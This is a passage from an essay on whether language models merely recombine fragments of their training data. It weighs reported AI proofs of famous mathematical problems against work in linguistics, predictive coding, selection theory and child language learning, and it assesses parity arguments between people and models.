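Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing breakdowns of this kind for related equations, using forces that were not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge built on their work and, with a lot of help from language models, obtained breakdowns with smooth forces. Buckmaster said explicitly that no language model had proposed this approach. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced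 a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

It's harder to say which ideas OpenAI's proof depends on. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the proof OpenAI published in words does not correspond to the one Lean checked. Someone who traces the ideas in the written proof may therefore be studying a different argument from the one Lean verified.

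In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, said the disproof "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". He added that nobody had credited the solution itself to a human, and that nobody should. The two remarks are consistent if the ideas came from people and the model chose how to use them.

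At least one result may contain a new method. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the best known approximate method is as hard as solving a large class of problems that probably have no fast solution. Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, published the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for her whole career. She complained that the paper was almost unreadable and named earlier results without saying why they applied. But she also wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, and this one was neither of the two that specialists would have expected.

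This was one expert's impression on the first evening, and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Her impression is still direct evidence against the prediction that models never produce new methods. If the claim is only that the new code, a recursive construction, is made of familiar operations, it is presumably true. But every code that people have invented could be described as made of familiar operations, so this version of the claim would no longer predict anything.

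### Mapping five proofs

Mathematicians had been saying that proofs found with AI range over more areas of mathematics than human ones. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely proofs of both kinds draw on existing mathematics. With Claude's help, he compared five proofs that exist in Lean. AI had found two of them, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. People had found the other three, which are proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture about sums of sets.

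Zador first divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers by title and topic. A program then assigned each file of Lean code to a field, based on the file's name and the names of the results in it. From this he calculated two numbers for each proof:

- The effective number of fields is 1 if every step belongs to one field, and $N$ if the steps are spread evenly over $N$ fields. An uneven spread gives a lower number.
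- The share of links between fields counts how often a step uses another step from a different field.

The Riemann proof ranked first on both measures, with 12 fields and 29 per cent of its links between fields. This agrees with specialists' first impressions. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and that Terence Tao saw in it much of the Langlands program, a web of connections between different parts of mathematics.

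Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the map comes from automatic analysis of text and code. For Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes, the program sorted the steps more roughly, using only file names. This weakens the most interesting comparison, because Fermat's Last Theorem is the only other number theory proof in the set. Because the five proofs are of five different theorems, we also can't separate the effect of who found a proof from the effect of what it proves. A theorem about prime numbers may need more fields than one about Fourier series.

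*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, rewrote the Riemann proof in about 300,000 lines within days. The original was about 58 times longer, so much of it was evidently unnecessary, and a map of the shorter proof might look different from a map of the original.

Zador concludes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, though experts are still working through the proof. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by looking much further ahead than a person can. In his view, the axioms already imply every theorem, and proving one means finding a route to it through an enormous tree of possible arguments. An AI trained on the literature of all fields can search every field for that route, which no person can do.

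Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. In October, he still thought current AI was not enough, and guessed that people and AI might make further progress together around 2050. He was wrong about the date, but the proof may turn out to make the kind of connection he described. If so, the absence of a new kind of mathematics doesn't make it a lesser achievement than experts had expected a proof to be.

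"Search" also needs explaining, because no computer can try more than a negligible share of the tree's paths. Deep Blue used a scoring rule, prepared with the help of chess experts, to identify promising positions. Nobody wrote down such a rule for Claude, so comparing it with Deep Blue still leaves the selection rule to be explained.

### Was the Riemann hypothesis a special case?

Williams recounts that in the six months leading up to the Riemann proof, models also settled Erdős's conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI released hundreds of other results at once. These other results make it less likely that the Riemann proof was a fluke or that the problem happened to suit machines.

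The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it was reasonable to ask of earlier results whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He does not think this is a reasonable question about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as the problem to watch for decades before a model solved it. The problem could still happen to suit machines, but forecasters did not expect it to be easy. According to Williams, a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance at 10 per cent that any further problem on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

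Many capable people had worked on these problems and had presumably tried the obvious combinations of known methods. If the solutions are all recombinations of existing methods, then finding the right combination was enough to solve some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Few people who cited "it only recombines" as a limit on what models can do would have predicted that before 2026.

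### Two ways to read the results

These results may show that recombination can achieve much more than its critics assumed. The Riemann proof derives from Stepanov's, Buckmaster and Alpöge began from the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and according to Gowers, the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture relied on difficult mathematics by people. Marcus points out that nobody has yet drawn new general lessons about mathematics from the Riemann proof. Someone who holds this view can still say that models recombine fragments of their training text, if "fragments" means methods, but has to give up the conclusion that models can't discover anything.

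On the other reading, finding such a combination is what people mean by intelligence. Number theorists had access to the same fragments for decades. If one of them had proposed replacing multiplicity with a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts, and it had worked, nobody would have objected that theta lifts were already in the textbooks. Poincaré defined mathematical invention as choosing well among combinations, and by that definition Claude invented part of this proof.

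Zador's comparison with Deep Blue suggests the objection that we don't usually give much credit for trying everything until something works. On this view, how much credit Claude deserves depends on how many bad ideas it went through for each good one. There is little public evidence on this. Alpöge's comment on the length of the chain, "And yet, what else could it be?", sounds more like someone seeing where an analogy leads than reading the output of a trial-and-error search. But he was describing how the idea looked afterwards, and could hardly see how Claude had arrived at it.

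The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof, and that it should show them why a theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, agrees that this understanding was missing at first. McBurnett quotes him as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

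That gap may close soon. By the end of November, Michael Rubinstein had used several models to produce a 265-page explanation, and Jimmie Adriazola had produced a 73-page one that lists the steps taken on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Thorne's talk on the proof. How much people have learned from a proof is a separate matter from how well the model chose its steps, since even a brilliant mathematician can write a proof that is hard to read.

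A more serious difficulty for the second reading is that the ability may be narrow. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to settle the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the quality of answers both during training and while the model works. Williams thinks that models able to settle the hypothesis might still struggle to produce a good wedding plan or podcast, because no program can check the quality of either.

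## Do people also recombine, with evolution and learning having shaped the choice?

People also build sentences from phrases they have met before. English speakers say "strong tea" and "heavy rain", although grammar would allow "powerful tea" and "dense rain". Warren and Erman (2000), in *The Idiom Principle and the Open Choice Principle*, calculated that ready-made phrases made up 52 to 58 per cent of the English they analysed. The linguist John Sinclair, who named the two principles in the title, thought that speakers alternate between picking whole phrases and picking words one at a time.

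The share depends on what counts as a phrase, and in another count it was 32 per cent. Oppenheim compared practice runs of a short speech with the final version and found that, on average, 66 per cent of the speech consisted of strings identical in both.

Most ready-made phrases are only a few words long, so a page can be half made of them without containing a long match to other text. Their frequent use is therefore compatible with Aerni and colleagues' finding that a typical human text shares no 50-character string with the web.

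### New sentences from remembered ones

In *From Exemplar to Grammar*, Bod (2009) turned this idea into a theory of how people learn and use grammar. In the theory, people remember the sentences they hear and how the words group into phrases. They can then reuse any part of this structure in a new sentence. From "Mary saw John", they can reuse the whole sentence, "Mary saw [someone]", "[someone] saw [someone]", or just the pattern of a subject followed by a predicate. The fragments range from exact strings to patterns that are nearly grammatical rules.

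Even two remembered sentences can produce an unlimited number of new ones, most of them with many possible structures that no listener would think of. So Bod needed a rule for choosing among structures. His rule was to prefer the one that takes the fewest pieces, and to break ties by choosing the pieces that are most common in memory. Suppose you remember "She saw the dog with the telescope" and now hear "She saw the dress with the telescope". You can build the new sentence from two pieces by replacing "the dog" with "the dress", which gives the reading in which she looks through the telescope. The reading in which the dress comes with a telescope takes at least three pieces, so a listener following the rule would choose the first reading.

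Bod tested the theory on recordings of a young child called Eve. English speakers ask "Is the girl who is crying alone?", not "Is the girl who crying is alone?", and linguists have often argued that children hear too few such questions to learn this from examples. Eve's recordings contain none. Bod's program combined random sets of three pieces from Eve's sentences, which produced 3,484 complete questions. About 40 per cent had the right form. Each of the two mistakes researchers usually look for appeared in about 7 per cent, and the remaining 46 per cent went wrong in other ways. When the program could use only small pieces, the most common form was wrong.

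This is decent evidence that large fragments with slots can serve some of the functions of grammatical rules, though it comes from one child and one type of question. But the correctly formed questions included nonsensical ones such as "Is that who is crying some noodles?" The procedure favours good grammar but doesn't take into account whether a question is worth asking. A version of the theory can be used to find the best sentence for a meaning that someone already wants to convey, but it doesn't explain how they came to want to convey it.

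### Saying something that fits

Noam Chomsky thought that theories of this kind miss the most important fact about language, which he called the creative aspect of language use in *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory* (1965). People can produce and understand an unlimited range of sentences, and their immediate surroundings do not control what they say. Chomsky traced the point to Descartes, who had added that people's remarks suit the situation and what others have just said. Chomsky thought speakers must have internalised an abstract system of rules that no inductive procedure could extract from the sentences they hear. Bod's experiment is some evidence against the claim about induction, although his program started from the assumption that sentences divide into phrases within phrases.

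In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi (2024) accepts that stock phrases are very common in speech, but argues that this doesn't affect Chomsky's point. Someone who sees a red chair might say "red", or "chair", or that their aunt had one like it. Chomsky had objected to Skinner that we can identify the stimulus only after hearing the reply. This objection is close to Dennett's complaint about Skinner's use of "similar".

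Carchidi denies that language models use language in this way. Models do produce an unlimited range of sentences, mostly appropriate ones, so the disagreement is about whether they use language freely. A model writes only when software runs it on some text, and the same text with the same random draws gives the same output. Recordings of speech can't show whether people are free in some stronger sense or are only unpredictable because nobody can observe everything that affects them.

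Chomsky's approach doesn't explain how people choose what to say, either. According to Carchidi, linguists in this tradition study the system that makes free use of language possible, and deliberately set aside why a person says one thing and not another, which may be beyond the reach of science. Bod and Chomsky disagree about where grammar comes from, but neither offers a rule for how people select what to say.

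### The parity argument

If people also reuse pieces, and nobody can state the rule by which they choose, then some popular reasons for denying that models think would apply to people too. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes the best-known recent version of this parity argument. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are confusing the process that shaped it with what it does now. He distinguishes several levels, and finds a counterpart in people for each:

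| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the learning method | Evolution | AI companies |
| What the learning method rewards | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What the learner ends up with | Knowledge of the world and ways of solving problems | Probably much the same |
| How the hardware does it | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of numbers, such as the curves that track line length |

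Evolution favoured whatever helped people survive and reproduce. But someone doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction or the job that good marks might lead to. A monk can even choose celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for having children.

The next level works similarly. In Alexander's admittedly simplified account, a child hears a teacher say "three plus three is" and learns to add partly because adding correctly predicts the next word. The child doesn't experience this as prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks by comparing two curves, a method nobody could have guessed from knowing that Anthropic trained it to predict tokens.

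Alexander is right that a process can reward one thing and produce a mechanism that works by doing something else, and the evolutionary half of the argument would be enough to establish this. The comparison at the second level is more open to dispute because it depends on a theory of the brain that scientists have not agreed on.

### Does the brain learn by predicting?

That theory is predictive coding, as described in *Predictive coding in psychopathology* (2026). The brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals from the senses. Higher levels of the brain, which represent abstract and slowly changing things, send predictions to lower levels, which handle immediate detail. The lower levels compare these predictions with the incoming signals and send only the errors back up to correct the guess. The brain also estimates how reliable each signal is. In thick fog, it would give less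 weight to signals from the eyes and more to what it already expected.

On this theory, a person walking through their own kitchen in the dark relies on detailed expectations, and an unexpected chair produces a large error. The error corrects those expectations, much as prediction errors correct a model during pretraining.

Predictive coding is influential, but how much of the brain it explains is far from settled. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) describes how it grew from an account of some effects in vision into a framework for perception, learning, movement and mental illness. Meanwhile, researchers have come to disagree about what counts as rigorous support for it.

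The evidence from language illustrates the difficulty. Electrical recordings show distinctive brain responses to words that don't fit their sentence, and researchers often interpret these responses as prediction errors. Numbers taken from inside language models also match brain activity unusually well, and one explanation is that brains and models both learn by predicting words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) proposes instead that models trained on prediction may learn features of language that are useful for many purposes, including whatever the brain is doing. If so, the match doesn't show that the brain's aim is prediction.

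The neuroscientist Romain Brette raises a more basic objection in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation* (2026). He points out that the founding model of predictive coding, from 1999, dealt with still images, so it had no next image to predict. Its "prediction" was a guess at the current image, and other neurons subtracted that guess from the input. That makes it a theory of how the brain represents signals efficiently.

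Brette also doubts that guessing the next pattern of sensations is much use. When you see clouds and take an umbrella, you rely on two conditional predictions, that you will get wet without it and stay dry with it. Neither specifies what your eyes will register at a particular moment, and taking the umbrella prevents the first outcome.

If Brette is right, "next-token predictor" describes a language model's training more literally than "next-sensation predictor" describes a person's. Alexander calls the analogy very close but not exact, and "very close" is probably too strong. But this weakens only the claim that people and models learn in the same way. We still can't infer what a model can do from how it learned.

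### Selection without a selector

Evolution also bears on the relocation objection. If a person chooses words well because of a good chooser in the brain, we can ask where that chooser came from, and then ask the same about whatever produced it. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue that this series of questions ends. Suppose a process regularly meets some requirement, as a speaker's sentences regularly fit the conversation. The fit could come from luck, from selection, or from something that guided the process in advance. Any such guidance was itself either lucky or the result of earlier selection. Luck doesn't explain regular success, so the explanation must eventually reach selection.

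Selection in this sense doesn't need anyone to do the selecting. Loose gravel has no tendency to move towards the edges of a road, but it collects there because passing tyres keep knocking stones out of every other place.

Natural selection works on the same principle, but the survivors also make copies of themselves, and the copies vary. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's 1995 book *Without Miracles*, contrasts Darwin's theory with the older one of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, in which animals change in useful ways during their lives and pass the changes on. Lamarck couldn't explain why the changes should be useful. Darwin's theory "removed all smartness from the process", so it satisfies Dennett's condition that an explanation of intelligence shouldn't rely on more intelligence. The immune system does something similar within one lifetime. It produces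 a huge variety of antibodies at random, and those that fit an invader multiply and vary further.

Blind variation is unlikely to find a rare combination in one go, but it can succeed when partial success counts. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, gives the example of a thief trying to guess the four-digit code for a stolen bank card. The machine accepts or rejects the whole code, so the thief may need 10,000 attempts. If the machine showed which digits were right, ten attempts would always be enough, because the thief could try 0000, then 1111, and so on. Evolution gets something like this digit-by-digit feedback when a slightly better eye helps an animal slightly more.

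The psychologist Donald Campbell claimed in 1960 that blind variation and selective retention underlies every real increase in knowledge, including scientific discovery. Critics reply that scientists' ideas aren't blind, since scientists aim them at a problem. Campbell answered that this aim comes from knowledge gained in earlier trials, and that beyond this knowledge even a scientist has to guess. Thomas Edison spent two years trying materials for a light-bulb filament, including hair from a man's red beard, before carbonised thread worked. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, reports that the argument had gone unresolved for more than fifty years, perhaps because neither side had properly defined "creativity" or "blindness".

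Gradient descent is a counterexample to the strongest version of Campbell's claim. It calculates which way to change each weight, so its steps aren't blind. Cziko accepts this and counts the standard method of training neural networks as a form of instruction rather than selection. He adds that any method that can calculate its steps must itself have come from earlier selection. In this case, evolution produced the people who invented gradient descent. The reinforcement learning used in post-training is closer to what Campbell had in mind, because the model produces varied solutions and a program rewards the ones that work.

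So the regress ends without an intelligent chooser, for both people and models. But evolution and gradient descent explain only how good selection rules can come to exist, not why a person or a model chose a particular word.

### The genome and the brain

If evolution supplied people's ability to choose, the genome had to carry it from one generation to the next. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and therefore holds 2 bits, which gives 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. In 2019 Tony Zador, the neuroscientist who later mapped the Riemann proof, compared the genome's capacity with what it would take to list the brain's connections. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with perhaps 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron in 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take

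$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits,

or about 460 terabytes. That is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it held nothing else.

The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain and changing it with experience, rather than a wiring diagram. Alexander uses the genome's small size to explain why evolution gave people learning methods instead of knowledge, and he includes walking among the things it left out.

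But a lot can be innate even with a small genome, because a short rule can specify a great many connections. The rule "connect each neuron to its nearest neighbours" could wire billions of neurons. A foal walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Zador himself concluded from his calculation that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring, which the genome encodes in compressed form, and that clever learning methods matter less than AI researchers tend to assume.

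Language models also have no clear counterpart to the genome. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 1,000 times as much space as the human genome. If its weights are compared to connections between neurons instead, the brain has about 250 times as many. The program that sets up and trains a model is far smaller than the genome, so a new model starts with much less built in than a newborn child may have.

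### A child's words and a model's

Children learn to talk from far less language than models get. In a 2023 article, the psychologist Michael Frank put the difference at four or five orders of magnitude. Children hear perhaps 2 to 7 million words a year, so a twelve-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. At 7 million words a year, a child would take about 1.6 million years to hear that many.

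Frank suggested several explanations. Children may start with concepts that models lack. They also connect words with what they see and touch, and they learn from people who respond to them. Sight isn't essential, since blind children learn to speak fluently, but any of the other factors could matter a great deal.

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition, tests how much a model can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, including transcripts of speech to children. In the first contest, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the organisers' tests, many of which cover grammar, than some models trained on trillions of words. This suggests that a network can learn which sentences are well formed without an inhuman amount of text. In 2024, no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models,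 so simply adding images doesn't seem to close the gap between models and children.

The comparison with children isn't exact, though. The winning model in the first contest was trained on the same text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. People also want much more from a chatbot than good grammar. Nobody has trained a model on 100 million words that can answer questions as well as the leading models do, but those models also know more law and chemistry than any twelve-year-old.

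The gap is good evidence that people and models learn differently, and that pretraining extracts much less from each sentence. Evolution might account for some of the difference by giving children a better starting point. In that case, part of a model's enormous training text makes up for the evolutionary history it lacks.

### Is pretraining evolution, childhood or neither?

That suggestion treats pretraining partly as a replacement for evolution. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, took a similar view in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calling pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has equipped it to do so. On this view, pretraining is a practical way to give a model a comparable start, so that it can then learn by reinforcement. But Karpathy also said that developers are not building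 animals, because models come from imitating what people put on the internet.

Alexander compares the companies that design the learning method to evolution, and pretraining to the learning a brain does in its lifetime. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), also compares training to learning within a lifetime, but rejects the analogy with evolution altogether. Pope was arguing about whether AI will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, but his reasons are useful here too.

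Evolution changes the genome slightly in each generation, and death then wipes out nearly everything the animals learned. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while evolution takes one small step. AI companies, by contrast, spend most of their computation training one large model and comparatively little trying out different designs. Pope doubted that all the tuning of GPT-4's design had used as much computation as its final training run.

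Pope's comparison seems to describe the mechanism of pretraining better. Each passage of text directly changes a model's weights, as experience changes the connections in a brain, whereas nothing an animal sees is written into its genes. Karpathy's better describes the purpose of pretraining, which starts from random weights and has to supply abilities that a newborn animal already has. Both can be right because they compare different aspects of pretraining.

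Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejected both comparisons when Patel interviewed him in September 2025. In his view, an animal learns by acting and seeing what happens, while a model in pretraining learns what a person would say and gets no feedback from the world on whether saying it was a good idea. Sutton also didn't think that children learn mainly by imitation. He thought that explaining how people and squirrels learn from consequences would explain most of intelligence.

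### Inheriting other people's choices

Sutton's objection applies to the parity argument as well. People got their ability to choose from natural selection and a lifetime of trial and error, whereas models got much of theirs from text that already reflected people's choices. Cziko distinguishes developing knowledge from transmitting it. Copying a program to a second computer gives that computer a new ability without any trial and error, but only because programmers went through a great deal of it earlier.

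But people also inherit selected material. A child who learns long division receives a method that other people invented, tested and simplified. Pope writes that culture lets one generation provide better "training data" for the next. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns gets passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Nearly everything an educated person knows, including most of their methods, is inherited this way, yet few people would call an engineer's calculation unintelligent because someone else invented calculus.

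People still differ from language models in that they collectively produced the culture they inherit, whereas no model has built up a body of knowledge without human writing to start from. This is a good reason to give people much of the credit for what models know. It's a weaker reason to deny that a model can choose well, since any single person also starts from knowledge that others produced.

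Sutton's point about consequences also holds better for pretraining than for current models as a whole, because post-training rewards success, though mostly where a program can check the answer. The weights normally stop changing once training ends, whereas a person who gives a friend bad advice can learn from the friend's reaction the next day.

### What parity can prove

A parity argument shows that a reason for denying models an ability would also deny people abilities they have. People can do mathematics even though evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, so a system can do things its training didn't directly reward. The fact that a model's training only rewarded prediction therefore doesn't show that the model can't reason. The same reply defeats the claim that a model can't be intelligent because it learned from what others had written, or because no intelligent being designed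 its selection rule.

How well the reply "but people do that too" answers the recombination claim depends on what the fragments are. People also recombine methods and ideas, so it is no criticism of a model to say that its answer recombines them. The reply fails if the fragments are long exact strings, because people usually copy fewer of these than models do. Anyone who makes this reply should be able to say which kind of fragment they mean.

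The fact that models, like people, were shaped by a process of selection or learning doesn't show that they are intelligent, because such processes can produce almost any level of ability. Natural selection also produced jellyfish, and gradient descent also trains programs that only filter spam.

Parity also doesn't answer a critic who points to a real difference between people and models, such as how little language a child needs. But that critic still has to explain why the difference matters. Needing 100,000 times as many examples makes a model a much worse learner than a child. It isn't obvious why it would make the division any less real when a model that has learned to divide works out how many taxis 37 people need.
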